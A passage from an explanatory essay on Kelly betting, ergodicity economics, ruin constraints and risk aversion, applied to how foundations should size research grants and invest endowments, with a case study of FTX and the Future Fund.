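Collins, who had criticized the first experiment, acknowledges that the second result is strong but still sees two weaknesses. Players had to remember what the images did instead of reading numbers, which leaves some ambiguity about the odds. They also earned money according to their share of the points won by a group of ten, so each additional point was worth less than the last and winnings had a ceiling. This probably mattered more in the multiplicative session, where totals can spread much further apart, and it could have made players more cautious there.

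Doctor and colleagues raised a deeper objection to the first experiment that also applies to the second. The researchers estimated η as if each choice stood alone, but players received money only at the end. A player with logarithmic utility for the final total might have 1,000 points and expect to gain another 5,000 from later additive gambles. A gamble over 300 points is small compared with 6,000, so the player will be almost risk-neutral. In the multiplicative session, later gambles scale gains and losses alike, so the same player stays cautious. A person with fixed tastes could therefore show some of the predicted switch. However, Skjold and colleagues found the switch in both halves of the session, which counts against this being the whole explanation, because the effect of future gambles should fade as fewer remain.

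Other evidence is more mixed. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) reports separate choice experiments. According to Skjold and colleagues, people in these experiments were more cautious about multiplicative gambles only when they had to decide quickly. They also mention an experiment by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey in which people bet repeatedly on a biased coin. The average stake was about 15%, fairly close to the Kelly stake of 20%, but stakes varied widely.

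These experiments suggest that people can adjust quickly to the way gains combine, at least in a game. They also show that the theory can be tested, which critics had denied. But how volunteers in Copenhagen behave with experimental money is little guide to how a foundation should choose a bet.

### When players can share the risk

Peters allows that the ensemble average matters to individuals in one case, when many players share their results. This case is important for donors, who may care more about the total that reaches a cause than about who gives it.

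Peters's coin becomes a good bet even for a small group if the members toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after every round.

| Number of players who share | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% |
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% |
| 10 | +4.0% |
| No limit | +5.0% |

Ten donors who each put everything into a different start-up could therefore do much better over many rounds by pooling their proceeds than by continuing alone. If all ten own the same shares, pooling doesn't help, because they all get the same returns.

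Collins makes a similar point with evolution. In the example, one type of animal always has one offspring, while another takes a gamble with equal chances of averaging 1.5 or 0.6 offspring. If each animal's gamble is independent, luck averages out across a large population of gamblers, which grows by about 5% a generation and soon outnumbers the cautious type, whose population stays constant. If one toss decides the result for every gambler in a generation, their population shrinks by about 5% a generation and eventually dies out. Gains compound in both cases, so knowing that they compound is not enough to choose between maximizing expected value and maximizing the growth of a single path.

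Steiner, Robson and Samuelson (2022), in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, established a general version of this result. Maximizing the growth of the whole population is equivalent to maximizing expected utility when individuals face independent risks, and to choosing a Kelly portfolio when they all face the same risk.

### Applying it to the survival of humanity

The economist Tyler Cowen asked the philosopher William MacAskill about a gamble with a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world. Each gamble multiplies expected happiness by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so someone who maximizes expected happiness should accept every time. The chance that the world still exists is about 1 in 500 after 59 gambles and less than one in a billion after 200.

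Some people who think about how to do the most good have suggested using ergodicity economics to rule out Cowen's gamble without giving up the idea that consequences are what matter. They would keep expected value for single choices and additive problems, and maximize growth wherever repeated choices compound.

But whether a choice counts as single or repeated depends on how someone describes it. Two tosses of Peters's coin are the same as one bet with a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%. A person who cares only about the final result should make the same choice under either description.

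Growth rates also can't rank dangers to humanity's survival. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a policy with a 10% annual chance of extinction has the same long-run growth rate as one with a one-in-a-million annual chance. Anyone trying to reduce existential risk has to distinguish between those policies, and can do so with either a limit on the chance of ruin or expected value.

Expected utility theory can also justify refusing Cowen's gamble. If extinction has a value of zero, someone who thinks that doubling the world's happiness would make the world less than 11% better should refuse to gamble even once. But the gamble should be accepted by someone who thinks the world would be exactly twice as good, and calling the process non-ergodic does not explain what is wrong with that view.

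### What is left for a funder

Returns on an invested endowment compound, so ergodicity economics recommends the Kelly share for it. The theory adds only a different argument for the Kelly rule, and that argument still depends on ignoring unlikely results. It also leads funders to ask whether gains add or multiply and whether anyone else shares the risk. Both questions are useful, but Kelly had already raised the first with his example of a gambler given a dollar a week to bet, and Christiano the second in his argument about donors who own the same shares.

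The theory departs from the Kelly tradition mainly in its claim that an investor's circumstances, rather than its taste for risk, should determine how much risk it takes. But a foundation's η mostly describes how quickly its cause runs out of good projects, so the claim has less appeal than it might if η were a matter of temperament. Suppose two foundations have equal endowments and access to the same stock market. One works in a field where returns are logarithmic (η = 1), and the other in a field with so few suitable researchers that η is 2. Under the Merton rule, the first should hold 153% of its endowment in stocks and the second 76%. Under ergodicity economics, both should hold 153%, because the calculation depends only on how the endowment grows and not on how many researchers each foundation could hire with the money.

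## Does a research grant behave like a Kelly bet?

Kelly named two "essential requirements" for the theory: the gambler must be able to reinvest profits and to vary the amount placed on each bet. A grantmaker can vary the size of its grants, within limits, but usually can't reinvest profits from them, even though returns on an invested endowment compound.

### The assumptions one by one

Unlike a winning bet, a successful grant produces knowledge instead of money. If a foundation grants a share f of its bankroll, it has 1 − f left whether the research succeeds or fails. Its growth rate from granting is therefore ln(1 − f), which is highest at f = 0, so the Kelly rule, taken literally, implies that the foundation should never make a grant.

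The foundation's grants don't return money that it can use for later grants. If its budget is fixed each year, it is like Kelly's gambler who can bet a dollar a week but can't reinvest his winnings. Kelly noted that if this gambler always maximized expected value, he would almost surely get ahead, in the long run, of anyone who divided the dollar differently. The foundation may still have reason to spread its grants, because each approach has diminishing returns, but that reason doesn't depend on how its bankroll grows.

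Kelly also assumed that the game never ends. Kelly wrote that if it stops after a known number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. A research project might take two or three years to show results. A foundation that waited for each result before placing its next bet would get 10 to 15 rounds in 30 years, far too few for the Kelly rule's long-run advantage to become reliable. The foundation could make hundreds of grants in that time, but most would run at the same time, so they wouldn't multiply each other's results.

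Kelly's assumption that stakes are divisible is less of a problem for grants. Funders can adjust the amount above the minimum that a project needs, or make part of it conditional on hiring, as Coefficient Giving did for Resolution.

The Kelly formula assumes that the probability of winning, p, is fixed before the bettor chooses a stake. This is true of roulette, where quadrupling a bet quadruples the winnings without changing the chance of winning. The assumption fails badly for research grants, because quadrupling a grant mostly raises the chance of the same discovery. If the chance of success is proportional to the square root of spending, and $1 million buys a 10% chance, then $4 million buys a 20% chance. The Kelly formula therefore can't describe the choice of grant size, but the expected-value formula for diminishing returns can.

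### What does compound

Some things that grants produce do compound, such as knowledge, because researchers build on earlier results. But Kelly bettors are cautious because a loss shrinks the base on which later gains build. A failed project leaves earlier discoveries intact, so this kind of compounding gives a funder no reason to be similarly cautious.

The returns from training researchers compound too, because some of them go on to train others. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a call for applicants to the training program that began as a students' side project, reports that the program has had 446 fellows over four years and that around 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety organizations. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, now mentors new fellows and runs Apollo Research, which he says "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Such figures probably make the program look more effective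 than it is. The most engaged alumni were the most likely to respond to a survey of former fellows, according to the analysis *Where do MATS alumni go?*, and respondents judged for themselves how much the program had helped them.

By one rough count, the AI safety field grew from 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. Some of that growth must come from new money and wider interest in AI, so the 40% rate is not the return on training researchers.

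Even if people do multiply in this way, a funder of training programs needs Kelly's caution only against risks that trainees share. One fellow's decision to leave the field has little effect on the others, so such losses average out across hundreds of fellows, as they did for the animals in Collins's example whose gambles were independent. For such risks, the funder should maximize the expected number of researchers.

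Reputation is more exposed to shared risk. Suppose a field receives $100 million a year from donors and its leaders stake its reputation on one prominent program. Success and failure are equally likely, and success would double donations while failure would cut them to a third. Donations rise by 17% on average, but one success and one failure leave the field with $67 million a year. If the leaders could commit only a quarter as much, which is the Kelly stake, donations would rise by 25% or fall by 17%, and the same two results would leave $104 million. The Kelly argument therefore applies fully to a field's standing with its donors, provided that the damage from a failure scales with how heavily the field backed the program.

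Some evidence exists on how much early success attracts later funding, though none of it comes from AI safety. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied young Dutch scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed an early-career grant of €250,000. Over the next eight years, the winners collected more than twice as much in further grants as the losers, a difference of about €180,000. Much of the gap arose because some losers stopped applying, as 40% of the losers applied for the next grant up, compared with 59% of the winners. The winners' publication and citation records were no better than the losers'.

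A later replication across 14 programs from six funders in Europe and North America found a weaker effect. Among applicants near the threshold, 20% of those with an early grant won a later one, compared with 18% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. In a statistical model of all 109,624 applications, earlier winners had an advantage, again mostly because they applied more often.

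These results are about individual careers. If the total budget for science is fixed, an extra €180,000 for one scientist means €180,000 less for others, so a scientist's funding can compound while the field's funding stays the same. For a funder, it matters more whether a grant brings the field money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

*Unique online experiments find success really does breed success* describes how researchers gave money to 100 of 200 new, unfunded projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Of the projects that received a gift, 70% went on to attract other donors, compared with 39% of the rest. But doubling the gift did not double the effect. A Kelly bettor's winnings rise in proportion to the stake, whereas here most of the benefit came from receiving any first gift at all. That favors many small first gifts over a few large ones.

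The evidence on larger charities is mixed. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for British lottery grants. The grants did not displace other income, and among medium-sized charities there was some sign that £1 of grant raised total income by more than £1. But earlier research in the United States and Canada had found that an extra dollar of government grants cut donations by 80 cents to a dollar, mainly because the charities did less fundraising. The 2014 paper also cites evidence that government grants reduce giving by other foundations, perhaps because foundations already know the charities and learn little from someone else's grant. AI safety has a few large, well-informed funders, so they may be more like the foundations in that evidence than like Kickstarter backers.

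A speculative grant could work as a Kelly bet through its effect on donors only if that effect were very large. If a project had a 10% chance of success, each dollar granted would have to bring in more than ten dollars in donations when the project succeeded for the field to gain money on average. If it brought in twenty, the Kelly stake would be 5.3% of the field's money, the same as for the long shot that pays twentyfold. None of these studies found an effect near that size. A funder can count later donations as a bonus, but the research itself has to justify a speculative grant.

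### Fifty grants at once

A gambler who wants to survive a losing streak keeps stakes small. A grantmaker can get some of the same protection by making many grants at once. Suppose a foundation can make either one grant of $50 million or 50 grants of $1 million, that every grant has a 10% chance of success, and that the large grant's success would be worth 50 small ones.

| What the foundation funds | Expected value, in small successes | Chance that everything fails |
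|---|---|---|
| One grant of $50 million | 5 | 90% |
| 50 independent grants of $1 million | 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 grants that all rest on one theory, which has a 50% chance of being right | 5 | 50% |

If the 50 grants are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. In the last row, each grant has a 20% chance of succeeding if the theory is right and no chance if it is wrong, which still gives each grant a 10% chance overall.

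All three options have the same expected value, so a funder who thinks that successes add up has no reason to prefer one of them. A funder who thinks that one success is enough has a strong reason to choose the independent grants. Even if splitting the money cut each project's chance of success from 10% to about 0.2%, the independent grants together would still have a 10% chance of producing at least one success, the same as the large grant.

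If the problem needs a laboratory costing $50 million, however, 50 small grants buy 50 failures.

### Bold play

Small bets can also be a mistake when the gambler needs a particular sum. Suppose someone has $50, needs $100 and can only bet on red at an American roulette wheel, which wins 18 times in 38. Staking the whole $50 once gives a 47% chance of reaching $100, while staking $1 at a time gives about a 0.5% chance. The casino keeps an average of 5 cents of every dollar staked, and the cautious player stakes far more in total.

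Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that, in general, when the odds are unfavorable, no strategy gives a gambler a better chance of reaching a target than the one they called bold play. The gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less (Schweinsberg, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*). *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* extends the result to players with a time limit, in a continuous version of the game.

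The theorem can fail when the gambler faces a cap on stakes. Suppose the target is $100, the cap is $30 and the gambler has $49. If he stakes $30 and loses, he has $19, and three wins bring that only to $98. If he stakes $29 and loses, he has $20, and three wins bring that to $100. If the odds are bad enough, that extra dollar makes staking $29 better than the bolder bet of $30. Funders face such a cap whenever a field can absorb only so much money at a time.

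The advice reverses when the odds are favorable and there is no time limit. In *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011) consider a gambler who has $100, wants $200, and can bet repeatedly on a coin that wins 60% of the time. Betting everything at once succeeds 60% of the time. Betting about a tenth of the bankroll each round succeeds more than 99.9% of the time and takes 45 rounds on average. Betting $1 each round is even safer but takes 500 rounds on average.

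A deadline brings large bets back even at favorable odds. Ekhad and Zeilberger find the best stake by working backward. With no rounds left, the gambler either has the money or does not. With T rounds left, the best stake is the one that maximizes

p × (chance of success after a win) + q × (chance of success after a loss)

where both chances assume the best play over the remaining T − 1 rounds. For the same gambler, with money that divides without limit, this gives:

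| Rounds before the deadline | Best first stake | Chance of doubling the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 38% | 68% |
| 17 | 20% | 80% |
| 101 | 8% | 98% |

With about 17 rounds to play, the gambler's best first stake happens to equal the Kelly stake. The best stake is larger than Kelly with fewer rounds and smaller with more, because the aim is to reach $200 and money beyond that is useless.

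The same thing happens with investments. Sid Browne worked out the corresponding strategy for when prices move continuously, and *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) gives the formula. With the American stock figures used earlier, an investor halfway to a target set relative to safe bills should hold 124% of wealth in stocks with ten years left and 393% with one year left. If the investor is still short of the target, the stake grows without limit as the deadline approaches.

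### The parasite and the deadline

A thought experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how much the number of rounds matters. All 1,024 residents of a town have a fatal parasite, and each gold coin pays to cure one of them, chosen at random. A donor has one gold coin. A pharmacist offers to flip a weighted coin that doubles the donor's money 51% of the time and otherwise loses it all. If the donor goes all in ten times, the chance of winning every flip and curing everyone is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. If the donor declines to play, each resident has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being cured. All-in betting therefore gives every resident a slightly better chance of survival, although it will almost certainly save nobody.

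A commenter pointed out that the donor in the example can play as many times as they like. If they could also choose the stake, and money were infinitely divisible, Kelly betting would be certain to save everyone eventually. Even with whole-coin bets, a near-Kelly strategy would succeed about 1 time in 26, rising to more than 94% of the time if each coin could be split into 100 parts.

With a 51% chance of winning each flip, the Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll, which then grows by 0.02% a round. Turning one coin into 1,024 takes about 35,000 rounds, or 24 days of nonstop flipping at one flip a minute. If the residents had only 20 minutes to live, the donor could not do much better than going all in, since the best strategy for 20 flips succeeds about 1 time in 770.

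Short AI timelines resemble the case with few flips. A funder that expects dangerous AI systems within five years, and whose projects take two years each, has two or three rounds left. It has no time to grow a small stake into a large one, and money unspent at the deadline may be of little use. Another commenter on the thought experiment offered a closer comparison, with virologists in a fast-moving pandemic. Their director can assign them to safe work that will save a modest number of people or to speculative work with a large possible payoff, but cannot store their labor for a better opportunity in ten years.

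A funder that expects decades of useful research is closer to unlimited play, but still not very close. Even with the 60% coin, a bettor would need about 340 rounds to multiply their money by 1,024.

A short deadline does not by itself justify putting everything into one project. The donor in the thought experiment bets everything on a single flip because the pharmacist offers only one at a time. A funder with two rounds left can still back 50 independent projects in each. The funder should concentrate its money only if nothing smaller than a full-scale program has a real chance of working, as with the gambler for whom $99 is no better than nothing.

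## When should fear of ruin or failure limit a bet?

A gambler who needs $100 has no reason to fear ruin if ending with $99 would be as bad as ending with nothing. Most funders have something to lose and may accept a lower average result to protect it, but how they should protect it depends on what they could lose.

### Four kinds of ruin

A foundation can lose its endowment. Money it has not yet granted compounds, so a large loss reduces how much it can do later. Gamblers fear the same kind of ruin, and the formulas for limiting ruin apply best here.

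A grant can do harm beyond the loss of the money. A $100,000 grant that helps someone publish a dangerous method could do more damage than a failed program that cost $50 million. Halving the grant may not help, because $50,000 may also be enough to publish the method. Screening helps more. The Future Fund, a charity that Bankman-Fried financed, let more than 100 outsiders choose grants and checked their choices mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that these checks stopped some grants that looked harmful, though they may also have stopped some good ones.

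A scandal can make a funder lose its standing with researchers, governments and other donors, and it may also hurt other organizations that work on the same cause. A funder rarely loses standing because a project fails when everyone knew it was a long shot.

Human extinction is the worst kind of ruin, but the risk of it is not by itself a reason to make small grants. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years. A foundation could cut that to 9.5% by granting its whole $100 million now, or to 9.8% by granting $20 million. The smaller grant keeps the other $80 million from being lost on failed research, but that money will be worthless if humanity dies out. A failed safety project wastes money and usually leaves the danger unchanged. Fear of extinction is therefore a reason to hold back only if the grant might increase the danger, or if the money could reduce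 it more later.

### Safety-first rules

In 1952, the economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule for investors who mainly want to avoid disaster. The investor chooses a floor, d, and then picks the portfolio with the smallest chance of a return below it. If returns follow a bell curve, this is the portfolio with the highest value of

(expected return − d) / standard deviation

The rule can give extreme advice. With the American stock figures used earlier, stocks return 10.2% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20.3%, and safe bills pay 3.9%. If the foundation's floor is 0%, the rule implies holding only bills, which never fall below it. If the floor is 5%, perhaps because the foundation spends 5% a year and wants to maintain its size, bills are certain to miss it. Holding only stocks gives a ratio of 0.26 and a 40% chance of missing the floor. Borrowing to double the stock holding gives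 a ratio of 0.28 and a 39% chance. More borrowing always raises the ratio a little, so the rule implies that the foundation should borrow without limit.

The advice reverses because Roy's rule is based on the probability of missing the floor, regardless of the size of the shortfall. As with bold play, the rule gives an investor who is likely to miss anyway no reason to avoid a larger shortfall.

A more common version sets a tolerable chance of disaster and maximizes the average return within that limit. Suppose the foundation accepts a 5% chance of losing more than 20% of its endowment in a year. On a bell curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the largest share w that it can hold in stocks solves

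3.9 + 6.3w − 1.645 × 20.3w = −20

This gives 88%, compared with 153% under the Kelly rule. The right share is probably lower, because crashes are more common in real markets than a bell curve implies. The limit also treats all losses beyond 20% alike, so it would allow a portfolio with a 4% chance of losing everything but not one with a 6% chance of losing 21%.

### How often a Kelly bettor loses half

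Limits for a single year say little about the worst point over many years. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, gives an approximate formula for the chance that a bettor will ever fall to a share x of the starting bankroll:

x^(2g/v)

Here g is the growth rate per round and v is the variance of the change in the logarithm of wealth. For small bets, someone who stakes c times the Kelly amount has a growth rate proportional to c − c²/2 and a variance proportional to c², with the same constant in both. The exponent is therefore (2c − c²)/c², and the chance becomes

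x^(2/c − 1)

The chance of ever falling to half the starting bankroll is 50% at full Kelly (0.5¹) and 12.5% at half Kelly (0.5³).

| Stake, as a multiple of Kelly | Chance of ever being down 20% | Chance of ever being down 50% | Chance of ever being down 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 51% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 31% | 2% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 79% | 46% |
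| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Below double Kelly, the bettor eventually recovers from these losses if the odds are right and the game goes on. But Thorp found that most cautious gamblers and investors who used the Kelly rule were uncomfortable with how often they lost a large part of their money, and preferred to bet less. A foundation that holds the full Kelly share of 153% in stocks has an even chance that its endowment will at some point be worth half of what it would have been worth in safe bills.

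### Setting the limit first

A bettor can also choose a tolerable loss and work out the stake from it. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, maximize the growth rate on the condition that the chance of ever falling below a share α of the starting bankroll stays under β. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they use a stricter condition that is easier to check:

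the average of R^(−λ) is at most 1, where λ = log β / log α

R is the factor by which one round multiplies the bankroll. Raising R to a negative power gives large losses heavy weight in the average. Any bet that meets this condition also meets the original limit.

For a 10% limit on the chance of ever losing more than 30%, α is 0.7, β is 0.1 and λ is 6.46. On the 60% even-money coin, the largest stake f that meets the condition solves

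0.6 × (1 + f)^(−6.46) + 0.4 × (1 − f)^(−6.46) = 1

The condition cuts the stake from the Kelly level of 20% of the bankroll to 5.4%, and growth falls from 2.0% to 0.9% a round. On the long shot that pays twentyfold, the stake falls from 5.3% to 1.2% and growth from 2.1% to 1.0%. The bettor gives up about half the growth in both cases. The condition also keeps the chance of ever losing half the bankroll below 0.5^6.46, or 1.1%.

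For a single bet that either wins or loses, this method gives a fractional Kelly stake. With many bets, it can do better than fractional Kelly because it can cut the most dangerous bets more than the others. Busseti and colleagues tested it on 19 risky bets over 100 rounds. The Kelly bettor's money grew by 6.2% a round but had a 40% chance of falling below 70% of its starting value. The limit reduced growth to 4.3% and the chance to 7%. When they loosened the limit until the chance was 10%, growth rose to 4.7%, compared with about 3.5% for a fractional Kelly bettor with the same risk. In a second test, with returns more like those of a stock portfolio, fractional Kelly did just as well.

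Limits matter most for bets that usually win a little and occasionally lose nearly everything. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives the example of a bet with a 95% chance of gaining 15% and a 5% chance of losing 95%. The Kelly stake is 67% of the bankroll, and the bankroll's largest drop along the way is then expected to be about 90%. Keeping that expected drop to 20% requires staking only about 10% of the bankroll.

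### When reaching the floor ends the game

A foundation may not get the chance to recover from a large loss. If its endowment halves, its board might close it, or its best staff might leave. In *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) worked out how the best bet changes when there is a floor below which the bettor can't keep playing. Their bettor chooses what share of wealth to stake, keeps that share fixed for the whole game, and aims to maximize the expected logarithm of final wealth. If wealth ever falls to the floor, the game ends and the bettor is left with a smaller sum.

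They proved that the best stake is always below Kelly. The proof assumes that the bets are favorable, that the floor is within reach before the game ends, that stopping is costly, and that wealth moves continuously instead of in jumps. The reason is easiest to see for a very long game, where the best stake maximizes growth multiplied by the chance of never reaching the floor:

(2c − c²) × (1 − x^(2/c − 1))

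Here x is the floor as a share of starting wealth. Growth peaks at full Kelly (c = 1), so staking slightly less barely reduces growth but noticeably improves the chance of survival.

The benchmark is an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, for which the Kelly stake is 10% of the bettor's money. If the bettor starts with 2.7 times the floor, the best stake for a very long game is 6.8%, and the chance of ever reaching the floor is 15%, compared with 37% at the Kelly stake. With 7.4 times the floor, the best stake is 8.3%. For a foundation that would have to close after losing half its endowment, the formula gives about 60% of the Kelly stake.

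The best stake also depends on the length of the game. If stopping is very costly, the best stake first falls as the game gets longer, because there is more time to reach the floor. It later rises toward its long-run value, because stopping costs money only once while growth keeps adding up. For a foundation with $100 million and a floor of $50 million, the best stake follows this pattern whenever stopping would leave less than $25 million.

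The result can reverse when wealth moves in jumps. Suppose the floor is $100, and a bettor who reaches or falls below it is always left with $90. A bettor with $105 who stakes 22% and loses would have about $82 left, but this rule raises that to $90. Near the floor, this bettor may do best to stake more than Kelly, because someone else bears part of the loss.

The requirement to keep a single stake is also a serious limitation, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A foundation that can adjust its investments could instead keep $50 million in cash and apply the Kelly rule only to the other $50 million. On the 60% coin, it would stake $10 million at first and less after each loss, so it would never reach the floor. This works only if it can keep adjusting, which is hard in a sudden crash.

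### FTX

Bankman-Fried argued publicly for bets far larger than the Kelly criterion recommends. His 2020 case rested on the small-donor argument, and he went further in two interviews in 2022. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes an exchange from one in April. The interviewer suggested that gambling $10 billion for an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be "madness" for an individual, but not so crazy for an altruist. Bankman-Fried said he completely agreed.

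In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried asked to assume that the two Earths could not interact and wondered how anyone could know that they faced such a bet, but he accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen said that playing repeatedly would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence." But repeated play would almost certainly leave nothing, as with the gamble that Cowen put to MacAskill.

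Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years* reports that Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, testified that he had called himself "truly risk neutral". According to Constantin, Ellison had claimed a similar attitude to risk.

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could give up to $1 billion. By late June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for work on AI worth a total of $20 million. Beckstead and colleagues list $5 million for Ought, which was building a language-model research assistant, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University, and up to $490,000 for a summer program in machine learning safety. The fund also made many small grants to individuals, such as $37,500 for one person's safety research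 and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for students, mostly in AI safety. By September the total had reached $160 million.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The fund's team resigned the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). The team said it would probably be unable to honor its commitments. Some grantees never received money they had been promised, and others tried to return grants before a court could order them to. People who had relied on a small grant to leave a job were especially vulnerable.

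Grantees with multi-year grants were at risk even after their first payment arrived. ProPublica, a news organization, had a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that ProPublica received the first part in February 2022 but that the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were put on hold. A funder whose wealth is tied up in one company can protect its grantees by setting aside cash whenever it promises a grant.

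The damage to effective altruism's reputation spread further. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of the movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, wrote that the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behavior or provided a "convenient rationalization" for it. 80,000 Hours, which had presented him as a positive example, withdrew its endorsement within a week of the bankruptcy.

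### Risk-taking and fraud

Fortune (2024) reports that a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts on November 2, 2023. On March 28, 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to pay $11 billion. His crime was taking customers' money, which is different from being willing to gamble his own. Donors can commit fraud even if they are cautious, and a risk-neutral donor can go broke through honest bets.

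Kaplan did think the two were connected. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), he said Bankman-Fried had weighed the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports that when the defense said Bankman-Fried made decisions "with math in his head", a prosecutor replied that Bankman-Fried would therefore do it again if the math seemed to justify it.

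But the math does not justify secretly betting other people's money if it counts everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a trader secretly stakes $10 of customers' money on a fair coin and keeps any profit. The trader gains $5 on average and the customers lose $5 on average, so the total gain is zero even before counting the damage to trust. The trader has the same incentive to gamble that Zhang and colleagues found near a floor, where someone else bears part of the loss.

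Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk may have been a mistake even without the fraud. Constantin points out that FTX borrowed against its own token, so it was exposed to any fall in the token's price. She adds that the Future Fund supported many small, new organizations, where returns diminish, so his case for risk neutrality did not fit his own giving. But Samuelson's objection to the Kelly criterion applies to any game of finite length, so she goes too far when she says that anyone unwilling to bet on zero-probability events should stake no more than Kelly recommends.

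### Aversion to risk in the good done

Some people want to avoid risk even when the stakes are measured in good done instead of money. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that this can be rational. Besides curvature, Buchak allows for a separate attitude, which is how much weight a person gives to the worse possibilities. Suppose the possible results have utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best. Their risk-weighted value is

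u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

If r(p) = p, the risk-weighted value of a gamble is its ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the funder is cautious, and the gamble's value is the average result of trying it twice independently and keeping the worse outcome. A grant with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90% chance of doing none has an expected value of 10 units. Its risk-weighted value is 0.1² × 100 = 1 unit, so this cautious funder would prefer a grant that is certain to do 2 units of good.

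This seems to count heavily against a single speculative grant, but less against each grant when a funder makes many. The same cautious funder would value 100 such grants, if they are independent, at about 831 units in total, or 8.3 per grant, compared with 1 per grant if it judged each separately. A funder who accepts Buchak's theory should therefore apply it to the whole portfolio and be nearly risk-neutral about small independent grants. Much of the caution remains if the grants all rest on one theory of how AI goes wrong.

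The main objection to Buchak's theory is that, like some defenses of ergodicity economics, it gives up the independence principle. As a result, a cautious person may refuse free information, or make a plan and later want to abandon it even though nothing unexpected happens. Buchak replies that a person can reasonably care about how good and bad results are spread across a gamble, which expected utility theory leaves out by valuing each result separately.

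Another objection, from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is that this kind of caution could make extinction look attractive. Suppose the future has an 80% chance of being worth 20 and a 20% chance of being terrible, at −50. Its expected value is 6, which is better than extinction at 0. But with r(p) = p², its value is −50 + 0.64 × 70, or −5.2, so a cautious person who accepts these numbers should prefer extinction. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the theory, or at least such strong caution.

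### Wanting to have made a difference

A donor may also have a more personal fear that their money will achieve nothing. In *On the Desire to Make a Difference*, Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas distinguish between wanting the world to go well and wanting to be the one who improved it. These two desires lead to the same choices if the donor is risk-neutral, but can lead to opposite choices if the donor is cautious.

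Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. One grant would buy bednets that save 10 lives if there is no catastrophe. Another would fund AI safety research with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. The table gives each grant's value in lives, using r(p) = p² for the cautious donors.

| Donor | Bednets | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
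| Risk-neutral | 9 | 8,000 |
| Cautious about how the world turns out | 8.1 | 14,400 |
| Cautious about the difference their own gift makes | 8.1 | 0.008 |

Two risk-averse donors can disagree completely about speculative research, depending on which risk they want to avoid. A donor worried about bad outcomes for the world gives extra weight to catastrophe, the worst outcome, and so values the research more than a risk-neutral donor would. But the research will almost certainly change nothing, so it has almost no value to a donor who mainly wants to avoid making no difference.

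Greaves and colleagues argue that caution about making a difference conflicts with benevolence, because it can lead a donor to choose an option that gives the world a worse range of results. Suppose the world will be worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. One grant adds 1 in both cases, giving 1 or 11. Another adds 12 in the bad case and subtracts 8 in the good case, giving 12 or 2. The second grant is better for the world, since it offers even chances of 2 and 12 instead of 1 and 11, but a donor who is afraid of making things worse may choose the first.

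This kind of caution also leads to worse results when many donors share it. Suppose 100 donors can each either do 1 unit of good for certain or take an independent 10% chance of doing 100. If they all choose the certain option, they do 100 units in total. If they all gamble, they do 1,000 on average, and the chance that they do less than 100 is about 1 in 38,000. Nearly everyone who cares about the total should want them all to gamble, but each donor who fears achieving nothing will choose the certain option.

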